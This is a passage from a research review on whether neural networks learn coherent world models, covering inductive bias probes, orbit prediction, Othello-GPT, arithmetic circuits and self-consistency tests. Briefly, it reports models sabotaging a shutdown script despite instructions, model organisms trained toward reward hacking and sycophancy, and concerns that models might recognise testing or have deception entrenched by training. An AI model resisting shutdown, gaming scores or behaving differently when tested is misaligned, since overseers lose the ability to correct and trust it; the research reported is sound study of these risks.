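Multi-token prediction clearly makes histories that lead to the same state more alike inside the model, but it does much less for the model's behaviour. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.114, a gain smaller than the margin of error, and distinction precision fell. Some of the extra similarity also moves the model towards wrongly merging different states. In the random graphs, four-token training raised the similarity of activations for the same position and goal from 0.29 to 0.44, but similarity for different positions with the same goal rose even more, from 0.11 to 0.30.

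In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next activations instead of several later tokens. A small extra network makes this prediction from only the current activations and the next token, so it can't look back at the history. They prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, the current activations must contain everything in the history that helps predict the future, as the summary in a perfect recurrent network must. The transformer then can't merge histories that have different futures, but it may still separate histories that have the same future, since activations that recorded the entire history would also allow perfect predictions.

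On the random-walk taxi data, their method scored 0.71 on compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training and 0.64 for multi-token prediction. They trained every model for six passes through the data, while Vafa and colleagues used one pass and got 0.50. Longer training may have helped more than the new loss did, although the two studies may differ in other ways.

Multi-token prediction made the model better at recovering from detours without improving its compression score. With random turns 75% of the time, ordinary training gave valid routes in 85% of trials, while multi-token prediction and the new method both gave 95%. A low compression score is a sign of an inconsistent world model, but it is not enough to predict how badly the model will handle unexpected events.

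## Whether models carry a learned world into new tasks

Someone who follows a game of Othello closely enough to see every legal move can also work out who has more discs. Most of the tests so far check a model only on the task it was trained for, and a model could pass them with knowledge that is useless for anything else. Researchers can check for this by training the model a little further on a new task and seeing whether it uses the world model it seemed to have learned.

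### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the fact that a few examples never fully determine a function. Every learner has to fill in the rest somehow, and the functions it tends to choose are its inductive bias. A model that has learned the true states of a world should favour functions that depend only on the state. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

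1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 input sequences and give each one the label of the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this small dataset, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
4. Record the copy's answers for other sequences.
5. Repeat for 100 datasets, then compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

The labels are arbitrary, so a state that is missing from the dataset has no right answer, and the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures how often two sequences get the same answer. If m(x) is the answer for sequence x, the two scores are

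- R-IB, for respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state;
- D-IB, for distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states.

A low R-IB indicates wrong splits, and a low D-IB indicates wrong merges.

Take four histories from the robot's corridor. "Right" (a) and "right, right, left" (b) lead to the middle, while "right, right" (c) and "right, right, left, right" (d) lead to the dock. Suppose a learner registers only whether the robot has ever been at the dock, which is true of b, c and d. Its answers after four datasets might be:

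| Labels in the dataset | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle 0, dock 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| middle 0, dock 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| middle 1, dock 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| middle 1, dock 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers for a and b match in two datasets out of four, and those for c and d match in all four, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Among the pairs that lead to different states, a matches c and d half the time and b matches them every time. The answers therefore differ in 4 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 4/16 = 0.25. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because two random labels are the same half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, this learner gets 0.5 on both.

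A model has to do well on both R-IB and D-IB, as with the compression and distinction scores, because always answering 0 gives a perfect R-IB and answering at random gives a perfect D-IB.

The probe depends only on whether two states are equal, so it gives the same result whether the researcher describes an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine". Linear probes gave very different results depending on that choice. But the researcher still has to specify the states, so the probe can only test a proposed world model, not discover one.

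### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that could also be used to answer many other questions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law as well.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions of planets moving around a star, using 10 million simulated sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than when the planet's current position is used as the prediction.

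In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers used a more general version of the probe, which compares the model with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. They fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets of simple functions of the state. The copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

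They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between planet and star, and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces it predicted. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance completely.

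I would be a mistake to read these formulas as five theories of gravity inside the network.

Symbolic regression returns a formula even when nothing simple fits, so the five formulas are better read as failed fits. When the researchers applied the search to the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law in all five samples, so the search itself works.

The comparison with the oracle isn't entirely fair, because the oracle is given each planet's mass. No model can work out the mass from positions alone, since it barely affects the orbit when the star is far heavier. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two known forces from each test orbit to the training data, after which only the distance varies within an orbit. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces separately for each orbit, so mass can't explain the poor predictions there.

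In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions along an orbit and ten values of the force, but weren't told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. The models surely had Newton's law in their training data, so the test measures whether they would apply it unprompted. Newer models may do better.

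### Corridors and Othello boards

The researchers ran the simpler version of the probe on two worlds with a finite number of states. One is a line of up to five positions, much like the robot's corridor, where each move is left, right or stay, and the other is Othello. They tested five architectures: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer designs that, like the first two, carry a summary forward from token to token. After pretraining on next-token prediction, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

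The table lists each score first without pretraining, then with it. The networks without pretraining started from random weights and were trained only on the small datasets.

| Architecture | Line of five: R-IB | Line of five: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
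| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, pretraining improved both scores for most networks, though the scores fell as the line got longer and the transformer consistently did worst. In Othello, pretraining on 20 million games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so it was no better at treating equal boards alike and was more likely to treat different ones as the same.

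Yet pretraining helped the same transformer answer other questions about the board. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 96% at saying which colour has more discs, and from 86% to 97% at saying whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half. These questions depend on individual squares, so they are easier to learn for a network that already tracks squares. Tracking squares doesn't help with random labels for whole boards, because two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. The probe's result for Othello therefore shows that the transformer doesn't treat each board as a single unit, which is a narrower failure than having learned nothing reusable.

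Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores also do better on such questions. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but leave out the signs. Correlations with the loss, calculated from their published figures, have almost the same values, but networks with higher combined scores had higher losses, the opposite of what they argue. Much of this correlation comes from the recurrent network without pretraining. Its combined score is about 23, while no other network exceeds 5, and it did worst on the question about edge squares. These figures don't support using the probe to predict how well a model will transfer.

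### Grouping states by their legal moves

If a network's inductive bias doesn't follow the true states, it may follow coarser groups of those states. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to reconstruct the whole Othello board and found that the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one. They suspected that the networks group together states with the same legal next tokens.

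On the line of five positions, this would merge the three inner ones, since all three moves are legal from each. The merge would be wrong because "right, right" is legal from the third position but not from the fourth. To test for such merges, the researchers split the D-IB score into one for pairs of different states that share their legal moves and one for pairs that don't. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second. On the line, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five architectures scored lower on the first kind in both worlds.

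The merging is only partial, since a network that fully merged boards with the same legal moves would score 0 on the first kind. Some of the gap may also arise because boards that share all their legal moves are probably more alike in other ways. On the line, two positions with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for two positions with different ones.

The finding seems to conflict with the belief-state experiments, where Shai and colleagues found that a transformer distinguished histories that led to the same next-token prediction. But the last layer alone didn't contain those distinctions.

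Fine-tuning normally attaches a new output to that last layer. With only 100 examples, the easiest solution is to reuse the information still in that layer, which is mostly what the next token depends on. Training could also change the earlier layers so that they pass on the missing distinctions, but if a coarser grouping already fits the examples, little error remains to drive that change. Both results can therefore hold for the same network, which would contain more information about the world than it uses when learning a new task. This explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, because the two studies tested different networks on different tasks. One test would be to attach the new output to the middle layers and see whether D-IB rises for boards with the same legal moves.

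### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to how the transformer received its data. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Each token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn the layout of space from the data, including that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501.

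It learned the layout only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token vectors of the published network, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. In small experiments with sine waves, the part of the layout that the probe couldn't explain followed

1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of different tokens and D is the amount of training data. Doubling V multiplies the unexplained part by 2.5, and doubling D divides it by 2.2. Using fewer tokens gives a better layout but coarser positions.

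Liu and colleagues call a poor spatial map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, since the force depends on distance, but that is probably too strong. The original transformer predicted positions extremely accurately, so its later layers must have recovered fine spatial detail in some form, even if a linear probe can't extract it from the token vectors.

A network given plain coordinates does not have to learn a layout, but its errors accumulated over each rollout until the simulated planet fell into the star or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, but not to the correct answer. This taught the network to recover from its own errors. With the best amount of noise, networks that used coordinates beat those that used tokens at every amount of training data.

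These networks still didn't learn Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). The networks seem to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, the probe recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

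Two positions favour the force because of how motion works over a short time step Δt. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, the next one is approximately

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + (F/m)·Δt²,

where m is the planet's mass. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last one bends the path. A network that can't see enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse has to calculate the bend.

The same formula weakens part of the evidence, because it makes each component of the force, horizontal and vertical, roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could therefore read both components from any network that holds the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's success in reading it is more convincing.

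### How far this rescues general-purpose models

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational forces, so the original failure doesn't come from the architecture alone. But the researchers chose an input of two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for. That choice also depends on their simplified data, where every planet orbits a star of the same mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a network can't tell from two positions how strongly a star pulls. It would need a longer history to work that out, but longer histories led to ellipses instead of forces.

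Choosing the network with the lower prediction error wouldn't favour the one that learned the force either. The Keplerian networks, which had long inputs, predicted distant positions better because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. General-purpose language models need long inputs for almost everything else they do, so nobody could train them on short inputs to make them learn the force.

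Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes. They didn't fine-tune the two-position network on new tasks, so it is unknown whether it would pass the inductive bias probe or only encodes a force that it can't reuse. Their results agree with Vafa and colleagues' main claim that a model can predict a world very well without learning the law behind it. They also show that the form of the input can determine which description the model learns.

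### Othello as a collection of local rules

Networks may learn simple rules in place of a general law. Researchers have found neurons in Othello-GPT that seem to follow such rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. This is often true but not always, since the move to A4 may have trapped discs in another direction instead.

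In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule detects a single line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

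To check that the network uses these neurons, the researchers switched off the ones for one such line and looked at positions where only that line made the move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to under a tenth of its previous value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% of cases where a different line made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

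These rules work alongside the board representation that probes and edits had found. Earlier layers work out who owns each square, and the rules in later layers use that information to find legal moves. The network seems to lack a single procedure that applies to every square. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all the moves in parallel, so it can't simply replay the game one move at a time. Many rules working side by side may suit it better.

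### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is harder to handle with local rules, because no short list of patterns covers every sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Meta's Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of its performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output any number in that range.

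Several patterns together can give the answer, although no single one does. If a second neuron favours numbers that end in 8, the candidates are 158, 168 and 178. A third that favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of patterns a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts the pattern applied to, and by less on other prompts.

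Later studies found more structure in the bag of heuristics that models use for arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and argues that this is organised calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that many neurons keep the same role whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code, although agreement is lower for division.

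*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B numbers August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle, where moving halfway round would give the same answer. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

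Feucht and colleagues confirmed this with interventions. When they copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. The model converts sums back to months less reliably than it adds. When it got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the activations still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

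The two accounts of arithmetic are more similar than they seem. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The position on the circle of length 10 gives the last digit, which is also one of the patterns in the bag. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that each of these parallel computations is ambiguous alone and only their combination gives an answer. So a mechanism made of simple parts can still be general.

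### Telling local rules from a world model

A network that uses many small rules may still have a world model, since a street map is also a collection of local facts. Whether the rules share one description of the state matters more. If they do, changing that description should change every answer that depends on it. Othello-GPT passes this test for legal moves, and Llama's addition neurons pass it across months, weekdays and hours.

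Rules that training has shaped one by one can also leave gaps where the data were sparse, and the chess opponents that searched for illegal replies exploited such gaps. A general procedure would work in rare positions for the same reason it works in common ones.

A third test is to change one of the world's rules and see how widely the network applies the change. Suppose a new version of Othello requires every trapped line to contain at least two discs, and the network trains on examples of this rule from only the top half of the board. A network with one rule for trapping discs should apply the change to the bottom half as well, while a network with separate neurons for each square and direction would probably have to learn it again there. The neurons that Singh and colleagues found suggest that Othello-GPT is closer to the network with separate neurons.

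## How consistent large language and video models are

For Othello or a street map, researchers can check a model's answers against a complete set of rules. No such rulebook covers everything people ask language models about, or everything that can happen in a video. Researchers can still compare a model with itself and check whether its answers could all be true of the same world. The comparison can run

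- across rewordings: does the answer stay the same when only the phrasing or an irrelevant detail changes?
- across repeated samples: does it stay the same when the model answers one question many times?
- across a conversation: do later answers fit earlier ones, and any choice the model has kept to itself?
- between text and video: does a generated video show what the same model predicts in words?

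### The same question twenty times

Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so they can give different answers to the same question. That alone doesn't make a model inconsistent. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may be indifferent between the answers, as *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) explains. Schlatter and colleagues found that models often sabotaged a script that would shut them down before they finished a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda largely eliminated this apparent self-preservation by making clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Indifference matters when a test forces a choice, such as whether to save people from one country or another. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

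Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions that are short, clear and hard to be indifferent about, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. A judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then read the 20 answers together and sorted them into groups that no single sincere speaker could hold at once. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

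H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

H is 0 when all the answers are compatible, 0.20 when one contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions.

The study covered 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of them Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. These models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, but none is fully consistent. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions. The average spread was 0.06, which is what a model would score if one of its 20 answers disagreed with the rest on about 30% of the questions.

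The test is lenient by design, and a low score doesn't show that a model is consistent. A contradictory answer that appears 1% of the time would be missing from 82% of sets of 20 answers. Most of the models that can reason before answering did so only briefly or not at all, and none of them worked as agents. The questions may also favour these models, because the researchers' idea of a clear-cut answer largely matches what developers train models to say. The judge was one of the 16 models. A smaller judge agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a set held one position or several, but that judge came from the same developer.

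To test the effect of rewording, the researchers asked 20 mostly factual questions, each neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as the offer of a tip and a threat. They separated variation between wordings from variation within a single wording. A model that said yes after every tip and no after every threat would vary only between wordings, while one that said yes half the time in both cases would vary only within them. Every standard model took one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, most of the variation occurred within a single wording.

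Twenty short questions are a small sample, and earlier studies found more sensitivity. For example, Sclar and colleagues found that answers change with formatting, even when the meaning stays the same.

### Fine-tuned models that contradict themselves

Safety researchers often fine-tune a model to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, and call the result a model organism. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became harmful on unrelated subjects too.

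Graham and colleagues ran their test on several model organisms built on GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning raised the average spread by between 0.10 and 0.85. The insecure-code model reached 0.89, equivalent to an even split between 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the insecure-code model claimed five incompatible identities. Another organism was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Hitler's biography, and it often answers "Who are you?" as Hitler. It is just as likely to name Hitler when the user asks "Who am I?", so the training seems to have made the model bring up Hitler everywhere without giving it a stable character.

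This matters because researchers usually report how often a model organism gives misaligned answers. A rate of 40% could come from a model that pursues a harmful aim whenever it is relevant, or from one that switches between incompatible roles at random. A method that detects or corrects random switching might not work on a model with a steady aim. The finding that narrow training has broad effects still holds, but it is risky to use these organisms to study how a consistently misaligned system would behave.

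Some of the incoherence could come from general damage to the models. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% for the insecure-code model and to 74% for a model trained to exploit scoring rules. Other fine-tuned models lost no accuracy but were still less coherent than GPT-4.1. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the spread but didn't bring it back to normal. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought it back to normal for two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

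### Whether larger models are more consistent

Hägele and colleagues (2026) had reported that models' errors become less coherent as models grow and reason for longer. Their measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples, as opposed to a constant bias. For multiple-choice questions it is roughly

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g),

where p_m is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and p_g is the share that give the right one.

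Graham and colleagues object that a model with eight right answers in nine samples gets the maximum score of 1, because p_m and p_g are then equal. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only (1/9)/(8/9) = 0.125. The measure can therefore rise as models improve, even if they change their answers less often. Four other measures, including how often two samples disagree, fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three open-weight families. Hägele and colleagues' measure shows whether a model's remaining errors are random or systematic, but it is a poor guide to how often the model contradicts itself.

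### Keeping a secret choice

A transcript shows when a model's answers contradict each other, but not when the model changes a choice it hasn't stated. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for such hidden changes with a version of twenty questions. A model receives a list of ten numbers or ten things, secretly picks one, and answers another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy which item it picked, and then continue the game in the original. The drift rate is the share of turns on which the named item changes.

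Suppose a model in a guessing game names the arctic bear as its chosen animal on one turn and the panda on the next, and all its answers so far fit both animals. Its choice has changed, but the other player can't tell from its answers.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Things: drift rate | Things: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
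| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

Nearly every game contained at least one change. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. GPT-4o's answers stayed compatible throughout, and so did Claude's in the number game, although Claude named a different number every time. DeepSeek's answers often conflicted. The contradiction figures are less certain than the change figures because Luo and colleagues define the score as the share of games without a contradiction but discuss it as the share with one. They also told the model that judged the number games to treat ambiguous cases as potential inconsistencies.

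The models may never have made a choice, so it may be wrong to say that the choice changed. A player can avoid contradictions without picking an item, as long as every answer leaves at least one item possible. When asked, the player can name any remaining item. Luo and colleagues report that the choice stays the same when it is written in the conversation, which fits this reading. An agent that has to stick to a plan should probably write it down.

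Stable choices and compatible answers also don't always improve together. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, with a penalty for moving away from its first choice. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered cut its contradictions with numbers from 81% to 29% of games but raised its drift rate from 38% to 54%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

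### What a character believes and what is true

Models are more consistent when the text supplies the facts they have to track. If a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked the cup's real color. Confusing the two would be a serious error, since stories and news reports contain many claims that only some people believe. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used interventions to find out how open models with 7 to 14 billion weights keep belief and reality separate.

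They found two mechanisms, each a small set of directions in the activations. A "value slot" holds the colour. A "router" at the end of the question determines whether the model reads out the believed colour or the true one.

To find the slot, the researchers copied activations along different directions from a passage where the value is red, and searched for directions that changed the model's answer about Anna's belief from blue to red. The same directions were 87% to 95% as effective at changing answers about the real colour. The slot therefore stores a colour but doesn't control whether the model treats it as believed or real. A linear probe could still perfectly distinguish believed from real colours using the activations at the colour word, so this is another case where a probe finds information that the edited mechanism doesn't use.

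For the router, the researchers copied directions from a passage that asserts a belief about a different object in a third colour. In every case, the model then answered with the believed colour from the question's own passage, where it normally gave the true colour. It never gave the third colour, as it would have if the copy had carried a colour with it. Copying from a passage about reality had the opposite effect. The models also depend on these directions in normal use. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router cut correct answers about the facts from 100% to 2%, and removing random directions had almost no effect.

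Models can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. For example, if Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, she should believe it is blue. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports the same arrangement of slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations.

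The passages are short and formulaic, and the answer is nearly always one of a few colours. They show that a model can keep separate accounts of one object, but not whether it can do so for dozens of characters across a novel.

### Physical laws in generated video

Videos of simple scenes can be checked against the laws of physics. In an early test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws. The generators did well on new scenes like those in training, and more varied training helped them with new combinations of familiar elements. They failed when conditions such as speed fell outside the training range. In those cases they seemed to imitate the closest training example, and closeness depended more on colour than on size, speed or shape. Colour had no effect on how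 the shapes moved, so the generators were grouping scenes by the wrong property.

Later benchmarks use more realistic footage. Some score how plausible a clip looks, and one by Motamed and colleagues (2026) compares generated clips with recordings of real experiments. These benchmarks compare videos with the outside world. *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also compares them with what the same model predicts in words.

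The researchers tested Cosmos3-Super, an NVIDIA model that produces both text and video, on four simple scenes. In one, a ball drops from height h and should rebound to a height of e²h, where e measures how bouncy it is. With e = 0.9, a 6 cm ball dropped from 20 cm should rise 16.2 cm, or 2.7 times its diameter. They gave the model the sizes and physical values and asked it to predict the outcome in text. Separately, they had it generate videos from a prompt that didn't mention the outcome.

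The text predictions were right on all 22 questions. The videos were much worse:

| Scene | What varied | Correct videos | What the videos showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball dropped on a block | bounciness | 1 of 24 | bouncing that hardly depended on bounciness |
| Cube on a ramp | friction | 24 of 48 | a cube that never slid |
| Cube pushed across a table | starting speed | 2 of 40 | much the same distance at every speed |
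| Pendulum | length | 0 of 32 | no swing, or one that was too wide |

The cube on the ramp should slide when the friction coefficient is below tan 25°, or about 0.47. It stayed still in all 48 videos, so the 24 correct ones are no evidence that the model took friction into account. The pushed cube should travel about one cube-width at the lowest speed and nine at the highest, but it typically travelled about ten at every speed. In both scenes, the video side wrongly grouped together physically different situations that the text side could distinguish. A planner that relied on these videos could therefore ignore friction.

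The wording of the prompt did affect the videos. When the prompt described the slide in detail, with positions at given times, the cube slid in six of eight videos. When the prompt wrongly described the pendulum as hanging still, the pendulum swung in only three of eight, compared with six or seven otherwise. A prompt's description can therefore cause or prevent an event, but it does little to control the event's size. Prompts that specified a swing of four bob-diameters produced a median swing of seven.

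The model's design makes the disagreement less strange. Its text and video sides have 31.2 billion weights each and share only about 1.6 billion. The video side has access to the text side's activations for the prompt, so information about friction could reach it, but the experiments don't show where that information gets lost. They also cover only one series of models. A smaller version, Cosmos3-Nano, was just as insensitive to the physical values. The paper gives two different ranges for the speeds tested, so the text questions and videos about the pushed cube may not match exactly.

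### Training a model to agree with itself

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this hides some failures. If a model praises a plan to a user who likes it and criticises the same plan to a user who doesn't, each answer may look reasonable alone. They propose scoring groups of related answers with a function φ, which is 0 when the answers fit together and −1 when they don't. Training then maximises

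(ordinary objective) + λ · (average of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Depending on φ, the model might have to give the same answer to two phrasings, give opposite answers to two contradictory statements, or describe its own behaviour accurately.

Training a model to be consistent is useful because checking whether two answers agree is often easier than knowing which one is right. The ordinary training objective is still needed, because a model could avoid contradicting itself by answering every question with the same vague sentence.

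A more serious objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in a scoring rule | 63% |
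| Relying on misleading cues in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy) | 25% |

One of the methods trains a model to have the same activations whether or not the prompt contains a cue that tends to trigger the fault. It cut the exploitation of scoring rules by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani's explanation is that the sycophantic models often misbehaved even without the cue, so training copied the fault from one prompt to the other. Exploiting a scoring rule took many forms, and training for agreement between prompts tended to suppress it. But this agreement may explain only part of the reduction, because a control that trained models on their own most likely answers also reduced this fault in 70% of runs.

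Sycophancy rose by an average of 20 points in raw Llama models but hardly changed in those that had already been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Africa and Mani tested narrowly fine-tuned models, the kind that Graham and colleagues found incoherent. That may be why consistency training improved many of them. Africa and Mani didn't test deception, but they expect it to be coherent. If it is, their account implies that consistency training could strengthen it.

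Pres and colleagues also worry that the strong pressure to be consistent in their proposal might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour accurately would be easier to oversee. That is true only if the training also covers situations in which the model would otherwise behave differently from its description.
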